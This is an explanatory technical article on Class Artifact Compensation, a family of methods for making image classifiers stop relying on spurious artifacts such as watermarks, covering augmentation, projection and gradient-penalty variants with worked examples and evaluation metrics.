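# Class Artifact Compensation: Removing a Learned Artifact by Augmentation, Projection or Gradient Penalty

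## Learned artifacts, their direction in activation space, and how a correction is judged

Class Artifact Compensation (ClArC) is a family of methods for correcting a trained neural network, usually an image classifier, that has learned to associate an artifact with a class. An artifact is a feature that has nothing to do with the task but co-occurs with a class in the training data, so a network can use it as a shortcut. The methods try to end the network's reliance on the artifact while leaving its other abilities intact. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (Anders, Weber and colleagues, 2020) introduced the first two variants, and *From Hope to Safety* (Dreyer, Pahde and colleagues, 2023) added a third. Both teams come from the Fraunhofer Heinrich Hertz Institute (HHI) and the Technical University in Berlin. The papers often call the use of such shortcuts a "Clever Hans" strategy, after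 a Berlin horse of the early 1900s that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its examiner's body language.

The standard example comes from ImageNet, a collection of about 1.2 million training images in 1,000 classes. Many images in the class "carton" have a watermark in Chinese characters across the middle. *Preemptively Pruning Clever-Hans Strategies in Deep Neural Networks* (2023) reports that 43.8% of the carton training images have a watermark or web address. A network trained on these images can learn to treat the characters as evidence for a carton, and it will then be more likely to classify a picture of an envelope as a carton if the same characters appear on it.

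Of the three variants, Augmentive ClArC (A-ClArC) continues training on data with the watermark added to images from other classes too, so that the watermark no longer indicates a carton. Projective ClArC (P-ClArC) leaves the trained weights unchanged and inserts a layer that sets the watermark's part of the network's internal representation to its typical value for clean images. Right-Reason ClArC (RR-ClArC) also continues training, but adds a penalty that grows the more a small change in the watermark's part of the representation would change the output.

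In *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces*, Chormai, Herrmann and colleagues (2022) measured how much the shortcut affects the accuracy of VGG-16, a widely used convolutional network. They took validation images of "carton" and of four classes that the network tends to confuse with it (crate, envelope, packet and safe), and put a Chinese watermark on a quarter of the images from those four classes. Accuracy fell from around 82% to 76%. If the five classes are equally large, a fifth of all the images were watermarked, so on balance roughly three in ten of the watermarked images went from right to wrong.

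Other classes besides cartons are affected too. In *Mark My Words*, Bykov, Müller and Höhne (2023) ran 20 pretrained models on 998 ImageNet images and on copies that each had a random string of seven characters added. For every output class, they measured how well the class score alone separated the copies from the originals. Chinese characters affected classes including "monitor", "broom", "apron" and "safe", and up to 285 of GoogLeNet's 1,000 outputs were susceptible. Latin letters mostly affected classes such as "web site" and "book jacket", where text is a reasonable clue.

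### Why ordinary testing and retraining fall short

A network that relies on an artifact can still score well on test data. Training and test images usually come from the same pool, so the artifact accompanies the same class and helps the network in both. Fraunhofer HHI's *Class Artifact Compensation*, the developers' page on the method, describes the result as a severe overestimate of how well the model generalizes. Chormai and colleagues point out that cross-validation, which repeatedly holds out a different part of the data for testing, has the same weakness.

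Anders and colleagues measured how much a learned artifact can reduce a network's accuracy. For each of the ten digits in MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, they coloured 20% of that digit's training images and trained a small network. All the networks scored about 99% on test data with the same colouring. When every test image was coloured, some networks fell to about 10%, which is what a network gets if it always predicts the digit that was coloured in training. Others lost little accuracy. An artifact in the data therefore does not guarantee that a network uses it, so one has to test the network itself. The fault shows up only when the test includes the artifact on other digits. A clean test set would have revealed little, because the networks did only about 0.02 percent better on test data with the original colouring than on entirely uncoloured digits.

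The obvious remedy, deleting the affected images and retraining from scratch, would discard more than two in five "carton" images, even though they still show perfectly good boxes. Anders and colleagues object more generally that deletion removes useful features along with the artifact, which hurts most when data are scarce, and that the original training may have been extremely expensive. Somebody also has to find the affected images first. Editing the artifact out of them is also difficult, because an opaque watermark destroys the pixels beneath it. Adding a watermark to a clean image is much easier than removing one, and A-ClArC takes advantage of this.

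### The artifact as a direction

ClArC mostly operates inside the network, at a layer that the user chooses. Everything up to and including that layer forms a feature extractor, which turns an input $x$ into a vector of $m$ numbers, the activation $a(x)$. Everything after it forms the head $\tilde f$, which turns activations into class scores (logits, before any conversion to probabilities). The whole network is then

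$$f(x) = \tilde f(a(x)).$$

In a convolutional layer, each channel produces a map of values, one for each position in the image. Dreyer and colleagues compute the artifact's direction from only the maximum of each map, which leaves one number per channel and discards the position.

Each example also needs an artifact label $t$, which is 1 if the artifact is present and 0 if it is absent. (One equation in the paper by Anders and colleagues has this reversed, but the formulas that follow it use $t = 1$ for artifact samples.) Marking each image yes or no takes little work compared with drawing a mask around every watermark.

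One fits a linear classifier to the labelled activations to separate the artifact samples from the clean ones. Its boundary is the hyperplane $h \cdot a + b = 0$, and the normal vector $h$ is the concept activation vector (CAV). It points towards the artifact side, so moving an activation along $h$ should make it more like that of a watermarked image. Dreyer and colleagues take both groups from the affected class only, which for the watermark would mean marked cartons and clean cartons. If the clean group contained envelopes and broomsticks, the hyperplane would partly separate boxes from other things, and a correction along $h$ would make the model worse at recognizing boxes. Even with well-chosen groups, the direction that best separates them may differ from the direction that leads from one to the other, which is why later researchers prefer a covariance-based CAV (signal-CAV) to one from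 a support vector machine (SVM-CAV).

In a constructed example, each activation vector has two components, $(s, u)$, where $s$ is the true signal and $u$ the artifact. The head computes the logit $1.0s + 0.8u$ and predicts class A if it is positive and class B if it is negative. Clean samples lie at (1, 0) for A and (-1, 0) for B. In training, the artifact occurs only with class A and adds 2 to $u$.

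| Sample | Activation | Logit | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, clean | (1, 0) | +1.0 | A |
| A, with artifact | (1, 2) | +2.6 | A |
| B, clean | (-1, 0) | -1.0 | B |
| B, with artifact | (-1, 2) | +0.6 | A (wrong) |

The last row is the envelope with a watermark. The true signal still points towards B, but the artifact's contribution of +1.6 outweighs it. A line at $u = 1$ separates the two kinds of A samples, so the CAV is $h = (0, 1)$. In this example the artifact has its own axis, which is not guaranteed in real networks.

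### Where the artifact labels come from

For known artifacts a person can label images by hand. To find unknown ones, Anders and colleagues start from heatmaps, which they make with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). LRP takes the score of one class and distributes it backwards through the network, layer by layer. In the simplest version, a neuron $k$ with relevance $R_k$ passes to each of its inputs $j$ a share proportional to what that input contributed,

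$$R_{j \leftarrow k} = \frac{a_j w_{jk}}{\sum_i a_i w_{ik}}\, R_k,$$

where $a_j$ is the input's activation and $w_{jk}$ the weight between the two. Each input adds up what it receives and passes it on in the same way, so the total stays the same (up to approximations) until it reaches the pixels. Positive pixels speak for the class, negative ones against it. Spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy) then compares the heatmaps of all training images of a class, links each to its most similar neighbours, and clusters the resulting graph. Cartons that the network recognizes by their shape tend to fall into one cluster, and those it recognizes by the Chinese characters into another. A person looks at the clusters and decides which of them show an artifact, and the images in such a cluster get $t = 1$.

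Anders and colleagues tested whether artifacts can be found without heatmaps, by looking for outliers among the activations directly. They used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and a detector designed for backdoors, which are triggers that an attacker plants in training images along with a false label. The detector scores each image by how far its activation lies from the class average along the direction of greatest variance. When they put a small patch on images from all classes and relabelled those images "airplane", the detector separated the tampered images perfectly from the rest. When they put the same patch on a quarter of the genuine airplanes, it did barely better than chance. This is probably because a frog labelled "airplane" is unusual for its class, whereas an airplane with a patch still resembles the other airplanes.

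SpRAy's labels are imperfect. On the carton watermark, Chormai and colleagues found that its most discriminative cluster identified the affected images with an AUROC of 0.842. (This is the chance that a randomly chosen watermarked image ranks above a randomly chosen clean one; 0.5 would be guessing.) SpRAy also has difficulty with groups of only a few affected images. A distinct cluster is not necessarily an artifact, either. In the class "swimming trunks", the two clusters that stood out most in the analysis by Anders and colleagues showed valid swimming trunks, and only the third showed the suspicious feature, bare male upper bodies. Deciding whether that feature is an artifact requires a judgement about the task, which a clustering algorithm cannot make.

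### Measuring what a correction achieved

A slight drop in accuracy on ordinary test data, where the artifact helps, is expected when a network stops using the artifact, but it could also mean that the correction merely damaged the network. Dreyer and colleagues therefore measure accuracy on two test sets, a clean one and a biased one in which every sample has the artifact. They compare the corrected model with a "Vanilla" model, which is fine-tuned for the same ten epochs (passes through the training data) without any correction, so that the benefit of extra training is not credited to the method.

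In the constructed example, with equal numbers of A and B, clean accuracy is 100% and biased accuracy is 50%. Accuracy would again be 100% on an ordinary test set, where only A samples have the artifact.

Biased accuracy is close to what a user cares about, but measuring it requires a way to produce the biased set. One can paste a timestamp onto any photograph, but a pasted artifact can cover something useful, and then even a network unaffected by the artifact itself will lose some accuracy. A shirt collar is harder to add, so Dreyer and colleagues used the test photographs that already showed one. Anders and colleagues sometimes added the CAV to the activations of clean images instead. This works for any artifact, but it shows only that the network has become insensitive to the CAV, so they also had to check with heatmaps that the CAV represented the right feature.

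The TCAV score looks at the head's gradient. It is the share of artifact samples for which a small step along the CAV raises the class score:

$$\text{TCAV} = \frac{\left|\{x \in X_{\text{bias}} : \nabla_a \tilde f(a(x)) \cdot h > 0\}\right|}{|X_{\text{bias}}|}.$$

Here $X_{\text{bias}}$ is the set of artifact samples. If the artifact has no systematic effect, the expected score is about 0.5. Scores near 1 or 0 mean that it consistently raises or lowers the class score, respectively. However, TCAV counts signs and ignores sizes. In the constructed example the gradient is (1.0, 0.8) everywhere, its product with $h$ is 0.8, and the TCAV score is 1. If a correction cuts the weight on $u$ from 0.8 to 0.01, the B sample with the artifact gets -0.98 and is safely in class B, but TCAV is still 1. The opposite error is also possible, since an artifact that strongly raises the class score of half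 the samples and strongly lowers that of the other half gets the ideal TCAV score of 0.5.

Latent sensitivity repairs this by averaging the size of the gradient along the CAV:

$$\text{TCAV}_{\text{sens}} = \frac{1}{|X_{\text{bias}}|} \sum_{x \in X_{\text{bias}}} \left|\nabla_a \tilde f(a(x)) \cdot h\right|.$$

In the example it drops from 0.8 to 0.01, as it should. The two measures also diverge in real networks. Dreyer and colleagues trained ImageNet models with a timestamp on half the images of the fish class "tench". To strengthen the shortcut, they also added the timestamp to 0.1% of images from all classes and relabelled those images as tench. In ResNet-18, another common convolutional network, A-ClArC lowered TCAV only from 100% to 87.8%, while latent sensitivity fell by 80%, from 4.35 to 0.87 in the paper's units.

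But those units are of little use for comparing networks. The uncorrected VGG-16 had a latent sensitivity of 1.07, about a quarter of ResNet-18's, and a lower TCAV, yet the timestamp lowered its accuracy by 25 points, compared with 14 for ResNet-18. The scale can shift even within one network. Halving both weights in the constructed example halves the sensitivity without changing any prediction, including the wrong one. Both measures also describe small steps, although a real artifact is a large one, and both depend on $h$. If the CAV is badly estimated, a network can appear corrected in the measured direction and still respond to the watermark.

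Artifact relevance avoids the CAV by going back to the pixels. Let $R_i$ be the relevance of pixel $i$ in an LRP heatmap and $M_i$ a mask that is 1 on the artifact and 0 elsewhere. The measure is the artifact's share of the total absolute relevance,

$$R_{\text{bias}} = \frac{\sum_i |R_i M_i|}{\sum_i |R_i|}.$$

For the uncorrected VGG-16, the timestamp's share was 19.6%. Treating $s$ and $u$ as two pixels in the constructed example gives an artifact sample a share of 1.6 / 2.6, or about 62%. This share is the same for A and B, although the prediction is right for one and wrong for the other, so one cannot tell from the share alone whether the artifact decides the outcome. The measure also works only for artifacts with a location. A change in brightness covers the whole image, so the mask would be 1 everywhere and the share would always be 100%. Dreyer and colleagues therefore report it only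 for the timestamp and the collar.

Some correction methods directly optimize these measures, which is another reason to interpret them cautiously. RR-ClArC penalizes the square of the same gradient product that latent sensitivity averages. Right for the Right Reasons (RRR), an older method in the comparisons, penalizes input gradients inside the artifact's mask and often has the lowest artifact relevance, which Dreyer and colleagues say is expected. A low value on the quantity a method optimizes shows that the optimization worked. Biased accuracy is a harder test because none of the three ClArC variants optimizes it directly, though A-ClArC comes close when the test adds the same artifact used in fine-tuning.

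## Fine-tuning on data with the artifact added, 2019 to 2022 (A-ClArC)

A-ClArC leaves the watermark on the carton images and adds it to all the other images. An artifact helps to predict a class only if it occurs more often with that class than with others, so responding to the watermark doesn't help a network that continues training on this data to predict the class. Anders and colleagues originally called this variant "Augmentative" ClArC. Their paper appeared as a preprint in December 2019 and in the journal *Information Fusion* in 2022.

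In the coloured-digits example, colouring more images quickly weakens the association between colour and digit. When 20% of one digit's training images are coloured and no others are, every coloured image shows that digit. Colouring a random half of all the images raises the coloured share to 60% for that digit and 50% for the others. With ten equally common digits, a coloured image then has about a 12% chance of showing the affected digit, barely more than the 10% for an image picked at random. Colouring every image would remove this difference, but the network would then never see an uncoloured digit during fine-tuning.

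### The forward artifact model

To do this with any artifact, one needs a function that turns a clean sample into one with the artifact. Anders and colleagues call it the forward artifact model and give three forms of it. (They write it as $h$. Since $h$ is already the CAV here, the function will be $g$.)

The simplest form adds the difference between two averages,

$$g(x) = x + (\bar x_{\text{art}} - \bar x_{\text{clean}}),$$

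where $\bar x_{\text{art}}$ is the mean of the artifact samples and $\bar x_{\text{clean}}$ the mean of the clean ones. In the constructed example, the A samples with and without the artifact lie at (1, 2) and (1, 0). The difference is (0, 2), and adding it to the clean B sample at (-1, 0) gives (-1, 2), as it should. But the result depends on which clean samples go into the average. If they come from A and B equally, their mean is (0, 0), the difference is (1, 2), and the B sample ends up at (0, 2) with its true signal erased. Addition also goes wrong for samples that already have the artifact, since it moves (1, 2) to (1, 4), twice the strength that occurs in the data.

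For a watermark, one can work with the pixels directly: cut the watermark out of an image and blend it into others. This is alpha blending,

$$g(x)_i = (1 - \alpha_i)\, x_i + \alpha_i w_i,$$

where $w_i$ is the watermark's value at pixel $i$ and $\alpha_i$ its opacity there, from 0 (outside the watermark) to 1 (fully opaque). A half-transparent white mark lifts a dark pixel from 0.2 to 0.6 but leaves a white pixel at 1, which simple addition could not do. The result is close to a real watermarked image. However, somebody has to make the cut-out, and many artifacts do not allow one. Dreyer and colleagues mention colour shifts and static traces of imaging equipment, which can overlie the features that the network should use.

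The third form needs only a direction. Let $v$ be the CAV scaled to unit length and $z$ the mean activation of the artifact samples. Then

$$g(a) = (I - vv^\top)\, a + vv^\top z.$$

The first term removes the component of the activation $a$ along $v$, and the second adds the corresponding component of the average artifact sample $z$. The sum is $a + (v \cdot z - v \cdot a)\, v$, so the activation's component along $v$ becomes equal to that of $z$, and everything perpendicular to $v$ stays the same. Dreyer and colleagues write the same map as $a + \gamma(x) h$, choosing the strength $\gamma(x)$ for each input so that the activation reaches the artifact average along $h$.

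In the constructed example, $v = (0, 1)$ and $z = (1, 2)$. The map sets $u$ to 2 for every sample and leaves $s$ unchanged. The clean B sample moves to (-1, 2), and an A sample that already has the artifact stays where it is, so this form does not add the artifact a second time. The vector $v$ must have unit length, because with (0, 2) in its place the formula would put the clean B sample at $u = 8$. The sign of $v$ does not matter, because it cancels in $vv^\top$.

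The affine map gives every sample the same amount of artifact, but real artifacts vary. For instance, Dreyer and colleagues noticed that a black timestamp on a dark background barely changes the activations. For such an image, the map adds an effect that the real timestamp would not have.

### The procedure

With the affine map, A-ClArC works as follows:

1. Choose a layer $l$ and compute the activations there for samples with and without the artifact.
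2. Estimate $v$ from these activations, and take the mean over the artifact samples as $z$.
3. Insert $g$ after layer $l$ as a random transform, which adds the artifact to some of the samples passing through and not to others.
4. Freeze the weights of all layers up to and including $l$.
5. Train the remaining layers with the usual loss and the correct class labels, then remove the transform.

Dreyer and colleagues describe a version that adds the artifact to all samples during fine-tuning.

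Inserting the transform without training would make the network worse. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) explains this with two decision boundaries, the true one and the one the network learned using the artifact. The two boundaries give different classes for B samples that carry the artifact, and the transform adds the artifact to every B sample. In the constructed example, it would move all clean B samples to (-1, 2), where the logit is +0.6 and the network predicts A.

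Training on this sample corrects the head. A logit of 0.6 corresponds to a probability of $1/(1 + e^{-0.6}) \approx 0.65$ for class A, although the label is B. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the weights is this misplaced probability times the activation, $0.65 \cdot (-1, 2) \approx (-0.65, 1.29)$. With a learning rate of 0.25 and the bias fixed at zero, one step gives

$$(1.0,\ 0.8) - 0.25 \cdot (-0.65,\ 1.29) \approx (1.16,\ 0.48).$$

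The artifact pointed to the wrong class and the true signal to the right one, so the artifact's weight shrinks and the signal's weight grows. The sample's logit is now about $-1.16 + 0.95 = -0.21$, so the head assigns it to B.

| Sample | Logit before | Logit after one step |
|---|---|---|
| A, clean | +1.0 | +1.16 |
| A, with artifact | +2.6 | +2.12 |
| B, clean | -1.0 | -1.16 |
| B, with artifact | +0.6 | -0.21 |

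All four predictions are correct after a single step, but the head still uses the artifact. Latent sensitivity has only dropped from 0.8 to 0.48, and the TCAV score is still 1.

More steps on the same sample would overshoot zero. After the fourth step, the weight on $u$ is about -0.02, so the artifact counts as evidence for B. Fine-tuning therefore also needs A samples with the artifact, which raise the weight while B samples with the artifact lower it. If both are equally common and the bias stays at zero, these effects cancel only when the weight is zero.

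Real networks also train their biases, so it matters whether some samples stay clean. If every sample has $u = 2$, the artifact's contribution is indistinguishable from a constant, and the bias can cancel it. Suppose fine-tuning starts from a weight of 0.8 and a bias of 0 and uses equal numbers of A and B samples, all with the artifact. Each step then changes the weight on $u$ by twice as much as the bias, and the weight approaches 0.16 while the bias approaches -0.32. At these values they cancel exactly for $u = 2$, so the training loss does not push them further. A fifth of the original weight remains, and every clean sample now has a logit that is 0.32 too low. Including clean samples prevents this, because they have $u = 0$ and are balanced only when the bias is zero.

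The artifact's weight can also survive because the loss rewards correct and confident predictions, which a head can achieve by relying more on the true signal instead of less on the artifact. With weights of (3.0, 0.8), for example, the B sample with the artifact has a logit of -1.4 and is safely in class B, yet the artifact's weight is the same as before the correction. As predictions become more confident, the gradients shrink and do less to reduce any remaining weight on the artifact. Dreyer and colleagues object more generally that A-ClArC regularizes the network only indirectly, so it may unlearn an artifact only partially. They also object that a change to the activations affects all classes at once, so the method cannot exempt a class for which the same feature is a legitimate clue.

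### Why the earlier layers stay frozen

The direction $v$ describes how one feature extractor represents the artifact. If fine-tuning changes the extractor's weights, the representation changes too, and $v$ may soon no longer match the artifact. Dreyer and colleagues give this as the reason for freezing all layers up to $l$ in RR-ClArC, and it also applies to A-ClArC. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* likewise recommends updating only the layers after the inserted transform.

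In A-ClArC, training the extractor would also make it possible for the watermark's signal to bypass the map $g$. Because $g$ overwrites the component along $v$, the earlier layers can affect the loss on a transformed sample only through other directions. The watermark still helps predict the class of the original artifact samples, since most of them belong to one class, so the extractor could learn to encode it along a direction that $g$ doesn't change. In the constructed example, if the extractor added part of the watermark's signal to $s$, that part would remain after the transform and the head would use it as evidence for A.

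However, the frozen extractor still detects the watermark as well as before, and A-ClArC only trains the head to ignore it. A new head later trained on the same activations, using data with the same fault, can relearn the shortcut.

### The original experiments

Anders and colleagues first tested the correction in a controlled setting, using the coloured digits. Colouring any digit leaves its shape visible, so a network that has stopped using colour should do about as well on coloured digits as on plain ones. Only networks that had learned to rely on the colour can regain much accuracy.

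The experiments on real artifacts used a 100-class subset of ImageNet. The artifact was blended into the pixels of the training images, and a VGG-16 was fine-tuned on them for 10 epochs. This clearly helped for the classes "carton" and "jigsaw puzzle" but hardly helped for "garbage truck".

A badly estimated CAV cannot explain the "garbage truck" result, because correction in pixel space does not use one. The small change in accuracy could mean that the network relied little on the artifact to begin with, as some of the digit networks did, or that the inserted artifact did not match what the network responded to. In the second case, the network still uses the shortcut.

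Ten epochs of fine-tuning were enough for a clear improvement on the other two classes, "carton" and "jigsaw puzzle", although Dreyer and colleagues write that cleaning, resampling or augmenting the input data is often insufficient in practice and requires full retraining. These results count against dismissing pixel-space augmentation altogether. But both artifacts were easy to reproduce in pixels, and with 100 classes instead of 1,000 the network probably had fewer similar classes to confuse with a carton.

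Anders and colleagues then moved the correction into activation space and compared layers 0, 4 and 10. In this experiment, the correction did not work for the class "ocarina" (a small wind instrument).

Such a failure is easy to miss during fine-tuning, because the head is trained on the artifact only in the form that $g$ gives it. If $v$ does not capture the real artifact, the head learns to ignore some other direction, and the training loss falls as usual. Testing on clean activations with the same $v$ added would not reveal the problem either.

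Anders and colleagues conclude that ClArC can significantly reduce a model's reliance on artifacts. Their results support a narrower claim for A-ClArC, because its success varied with the class and, in activation space, also with the layer.

### Which layer to correct

Anders and colleagues compared layers and concluded that, as a practical rule, simple artifacts are best corrected at early layers and complex ones at late layers. This is probably because the affine map can represent an artifact only as a fixed direction, and how well that works depends on what the preceding layers have computed.

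If the artifact is a bright dot of value 1 that is equally likely to appear on any pixel of a four-pixel strip, the average difference at the input between strips with and without the dot is 0.25 on every pixel. Adding this difference slightly brightens the whole strip instead of adding a dot, so learning to ignore it does not teach the head to ignore dots. Suppose a later layer has a channel that detects dots and keeps only its maximum over all positions. That channel is 1 when there is a dot anywhere and 0 otherwise, so a single direction at that layer describes the artifact exactly. Similarly, the strokes of a text watermark vary from image to image, and only a later layer can combine them into something like "Chinese characters".

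The reverse is true of an overall increase in brightness. At the input, brightening by 0.5 is a fixed direction because it adds the same amount to every pixel of every image, as long as no pixel reaches its maximum. Suppose a neuron then computes $\max(0, x - 1)$, and its input $x$ rises by the same 0.5. If $x$ was 0.2, the output stays at 0. If $x$ was 1.0, the output rises from 0 to 0.5. The same artifact therefore produces different shifts, and every further layer can add more such differences, until no single direction fits all images.

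An early correction also freezes fewer layers, so more of the network can adapt. With a late correction, if the frozen layers have already mixed a simple artifact with useful features, the head may not be able to ignore the artifact without losing part of those features.

The rule matters for interpreting later tests of A-ClArC. Dreyer and colleagues corrected all their models at the last convolutional layer, reasoning that features there are most likely to be disentangled. One of their artifacts was a very simple one, an increase in the brightness of hand radiographs. If the rule also holds for their networks, they tested A-ClArC on this artifact at an unfavourable layer, and their results may understate how well it can correct for brightness.

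## Projecting the artifact direction out without retraining, 2019 to 2022 (P-ClArC)

A-ClArC uses an affine map to add the artifact to clean samples during fine-tuning. P-ClArC applies the map in the opposite direction, setting every sample's artifact level to that of a clean sample each time the network runs, without changing any weights.

### The backward artifact model

Let $v$ again be the CAV scaled to unit length, but let $z$ now be the mean activation of artifact-free samples. The map is

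$$g_-(a) = (I - vv^\top)\, a + vv^\top z = a + (v \cdot z - v \cdot a)\, v.$$

Anders and colleagues call $g_-$ the backward artifact model. P-ClArC estimates $v$ as A-ClArC does, then inserts $g_-$ after the chosen layer $l$ and leaves it there. This adds one inner product and one vector addition per activation, which is negligible compared with the rest of the network's computation.

The backward map can't exactly undo the forward map, because the forward map overwrites the component along $v$. For example, the forward map moves a clean B sample from (-1, 0.3) to (-1, 2), and the backward map then moves it to (-1, 0), so the 0.3 is lost. Applying the backward map directly to the clean sample also moves it from (-1, 0.3) to (-1, 0). The mean of the clean samples stays the same, since $z$ is that mean, but the samples lose all their differences along $v$. This is harmless as long as those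 differences are unrelated to the class.

Several artifacts need several directions, and *Reactive Model Correction* (2024) then takes $z$ from samples that are free of all of them.

### What the projection does to the head

The effect is easiest to see with a linear head, $\tilde f(a) = w^\top a + b$. Putting $g_-(a)$ in place of $a$ gives

$$\tilde f(g_-(a)) = w^\top (I - vv^\top)\, a + \left[\, b + (w^\top v)(v^\top z) \,\right].$$

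This is again a linear head, with weights $w^\top(I - vv^\top)$ and a shifted bias, so one could write these values into the network and drop the extra layer. The new weights have no component along $v$, because $v$ has unit length and $w^\top(I - vv^\top)v = w^\top v - w^\top v = 0$.

Most heads contain several nonlinear layers, and no single set of linear weights describes them. The invariance holds for them as well. For any activation $a$ and any number $c$,

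$$g_-(a + cv) = g_-(a),$$

since the map overwrites whatever was along $v$. The head receives the same vector in both cases and must produce the same output. A-ClArC only trains the head towards this kind of insensitivity, and may stop short of it. With P-ClArC it is exact and holds for every input, including inputs unlike anything in the training data. But the guarantee concerns the vector $v$ at one layer. Whether it extends to the watermark depends on how well $v$ represents the watermark.

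In the constructed example, the head's weights are (1.0, 0.8). With $v = (0, 1)$ and $z = (0, 0)$, the weights become (1.0, 0) and the bias stays at zero. The B sample with the artifact moves from (-1, 2) to (-1, 0), which changes its logit from +0.6 to -1, so the head now classifies it correctly.

No training was necessary because the projection moves samples to where the head already classifies them correctly. This fails if the network cannot recognize clean samples of class A. For instance, if the head had a bias of -1.2, A samples would score +1.4 with the artifact and -0.2 without it. The projection would give all of them -0.2, and only fine-tuning could make the head rely more on the true signal.

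### Where the boundary ends up

The formula depends on $z$ only through $v \cdot z$, the clean samples' average component along $v$. In the example, the original decision boundary is $s + 0.8u = 0$. The projection replaces $u$ with $v \cdot z$ for every sample, so the boundary becomes $s = -0.8\,(v \cdot z)$, which is parallel to the artifact axis and crosses the original boundary at $u = v \cdot z$. The choice of $z$ therefore sets the artifact level at which the network classifies every sample.

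At the clean level of 0, the boundary lies at $s = 0$, midway between the classes. At a level of 1, halfway to the artifact samples, it lies at $s = -0.8$, and B samples get a logit of only -0.2. At a level of 2, the boundary is at $s = -1.6$, and the model classifies all B samples as A. This last case is A-ClArC's forward map before any fine-tuning.

A plain projection would set the component to zero instead of to the clean mean. The two are the same here only because the clean samples lie at $u = 0$. Suppose every activation had 3 more units of $u$, and the head had a bias of -2.4 to compensate, so that the original logits stayed the same. Setting $u$ to zero would then give every sample the logit $s - 2.4$, which would put all A samples in class B. Setting it to the clean mean of 3 would give the correct logit, $s$. In a real network there is no reason to expect clean activations to average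 zero along a CAV, so the second term of the map matters.

### The orthogonality assumption

The projection removes everything along $v$, including any part of a useful concept that lies in that direction. Anders and colleagues therefore assume that every other concept is orthogonal to $v$.

How much of a concept is lost otherwise depends on the angle between its direction and $v$. *Hidden, Not Deleted* (Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri, 2026) gives the general formula: if the concept's direction has unit length and its cosine with $v$ is $\rho$, the projection leaves a vector with squared length $1 - \rho^2$. At a cosine of 0.6, the squared length is 0.64, so the vector keeps 80% of its length. The effect on the output can be much larger than this 20% reduction.

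Suppose the CAV in the constructed example is (0.6, 0.8) instead of (0, 1). This error could arise if three quarters of the clean group were B samples. The clean group's mean would then be (-0.5, 0), and subtracting it from the artifact samples' position at (1, 2) would give (1.5, 2). Scaling this to unit length gives (0.6, 0.8). Let $z$ still be (0, 0), the average over equal numbers of clean A and B samples.

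A clean sample from class A at (1, 0) has a component of 0.6 along this $v$. Subtracting 0.6 times $v$ moves it to (0.64, -0.48), where the logit is $0.64 - 0.384 = 0.256$. A class A sample with the artifact has a component of 2.2 and moves to (-0.32, 0.24), where the logit is -0.128, so the head now assigns it to B.

| Sample | Logit, uncorrected | Projected with v = (0, 1) | Projected with v = (0.6, 0.8) |
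|---|---|---|---|
| A, clean | +1.0 | +1.0 | +0.256 |
| A, with artifact | +2.6 | +1.0 | -0.128 (wrong) |
| B, clean | -1.0 | -1.0 | -0.256 |
| B, with artifact | +0.6 (wrong) | -1.0 | -0.64 |

The effective weights are now (0.256, -0.192). The weight on the true signal has fallen by about three quarters, and the artifact has become evidence for class B. Accuracy on samples with the artifact is 50%, the same as before the correction, but the errors now fall on A instead of B. This happens even though the output is constant along $v$.

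The choice of clean samples for $z$ matters more when the direction is wrong. With $v = (0, 1)$, it makes no difference whether $z$ comes from both classes or only from clean A samples, but with $v = (0.6, 0.8)$, using only clean A samples would add 0.744 to every logit and put all B samples into class A. The projection can also produce negative activations, such as the -0.48 above. If layer $l$ ends in a ReLU, which never outputs negative numbers, the head was not trained on such activations.

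These errors came from a badly estimated direction. Even with a correct estimate, projection also removes part of the true signal if the network represents the artifact and the signal along overlapping directions. If the artifact actually shifts activations by (1.5, 2), which is along (0.6, 0.8), the projection removes it completely. With or without the artifact, A samples then get +0.256 and B samples get -0.256. All four predictions are right, but the margins are only about a quarter of the original, so noise can more easily push a sample across the boundary.

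The linear map that sends $(s, u)$ to $(s - 0.75u,\ 0)$ would avoid this loss. It removes the direction (0.6, 0.8) and leaves the true signal at full strength. This is an oblique projection, which moves points at an angle instead of perpendicular to the space they land in. Samanta and colleagues prove that any linear map that removes one direction and preserves another must lengthen some vectors by a factor of at least $1/\sqrt{1 - \rho^2}$, where $\rho$ is the cosine between the two directions. The factor is 1.25 at a cosine of 0.6 and about 7 at 0.99, and noise in the activations can grow with it. No such map exists if the two directions are the same or opposite.

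*LEACE* (2023) arrives at oblique projections from a different goal. It describes how to make a concept undetectable to any linear classifier while changing the activations as little as possible on average. Undetectability determines which directions must be removed but not where the projected points should land, and the perpendicular projection that P-ClArC uses generally changes the activations more than necessary.

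Samanta and colleagues also tested the extreme case in small autoencoders, networks that here compressed 16 features into four dimensions and then reconstructed them. They placed two of the features in exactly opposite directions. Projecting out one of them reduced its detection from an AUROC of 0.853 to chance, as intended, but also more than doubled the mean reconstruction error for the other, from 0.0203 to 0.0457. LEACE did hardly better, at 0.0440. Because the researchers imposed this overlap on very small networks, the size of the damage can't be used to predict the damage in image classifiers. The result does confirm that the shared direction causes the problem and that a more sophisticated linear map cannot always avoid it.

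### Suppressing and unlearning

Anders and colleagues distinguish between unlearning an artifact, which is the aim of A-ClArC, and suppressing it, which is all that P-ClArC does. In the constructed example, the head keeps its weight of 0.8 on $u$ after the projection, but its input $u$ is always 0. If someone removes the inserted layer, the B sample with the artifact is classified as A again.

It is therefore important to state where latent sensitivity is measured. Taking the gradient with respect to the activations that enter the inserted layer gives exactly zero, which describes the corrected network as a whole. Taking it with respect to the activations that leave the layer still gives 0.8, which describes what the head has learned. A TCAV score is of little use at the layer's input. Every gradient product there is zero, so none is positive, and the score is 0 (or arbitrary because of rounding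 error) instead of the ideal 0.5.

Suppression lets a user switch the correction off, try another direction within minutes, or keep several versions for one set of weights. But it is more fragile, because anyone who copies the weights without the extra layer gets the uncorrected network, and later training of the earlier layers can undo the correction. A-ClArC freezes the earlier layers for the same reason.

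The two are less distinct than the terms suggest, however. Samanta and colleagues trained autoencoders to stop outputting one feature while keeping the encoder, the part that compresses the input, fixed. The output for that feature became almost inactive, and its AUROC fell to 0.505. Restoring a single bias to its earlier value raised the average AUROC over 100 networks to 0.815. The training had mostly pushed the signal below the threshold of the output's ReLU. Fine-tuning with a frozen feature extractor, as in A-ClArC, may likewise hide some of what the model seems to have unlearned.

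### The original experiments

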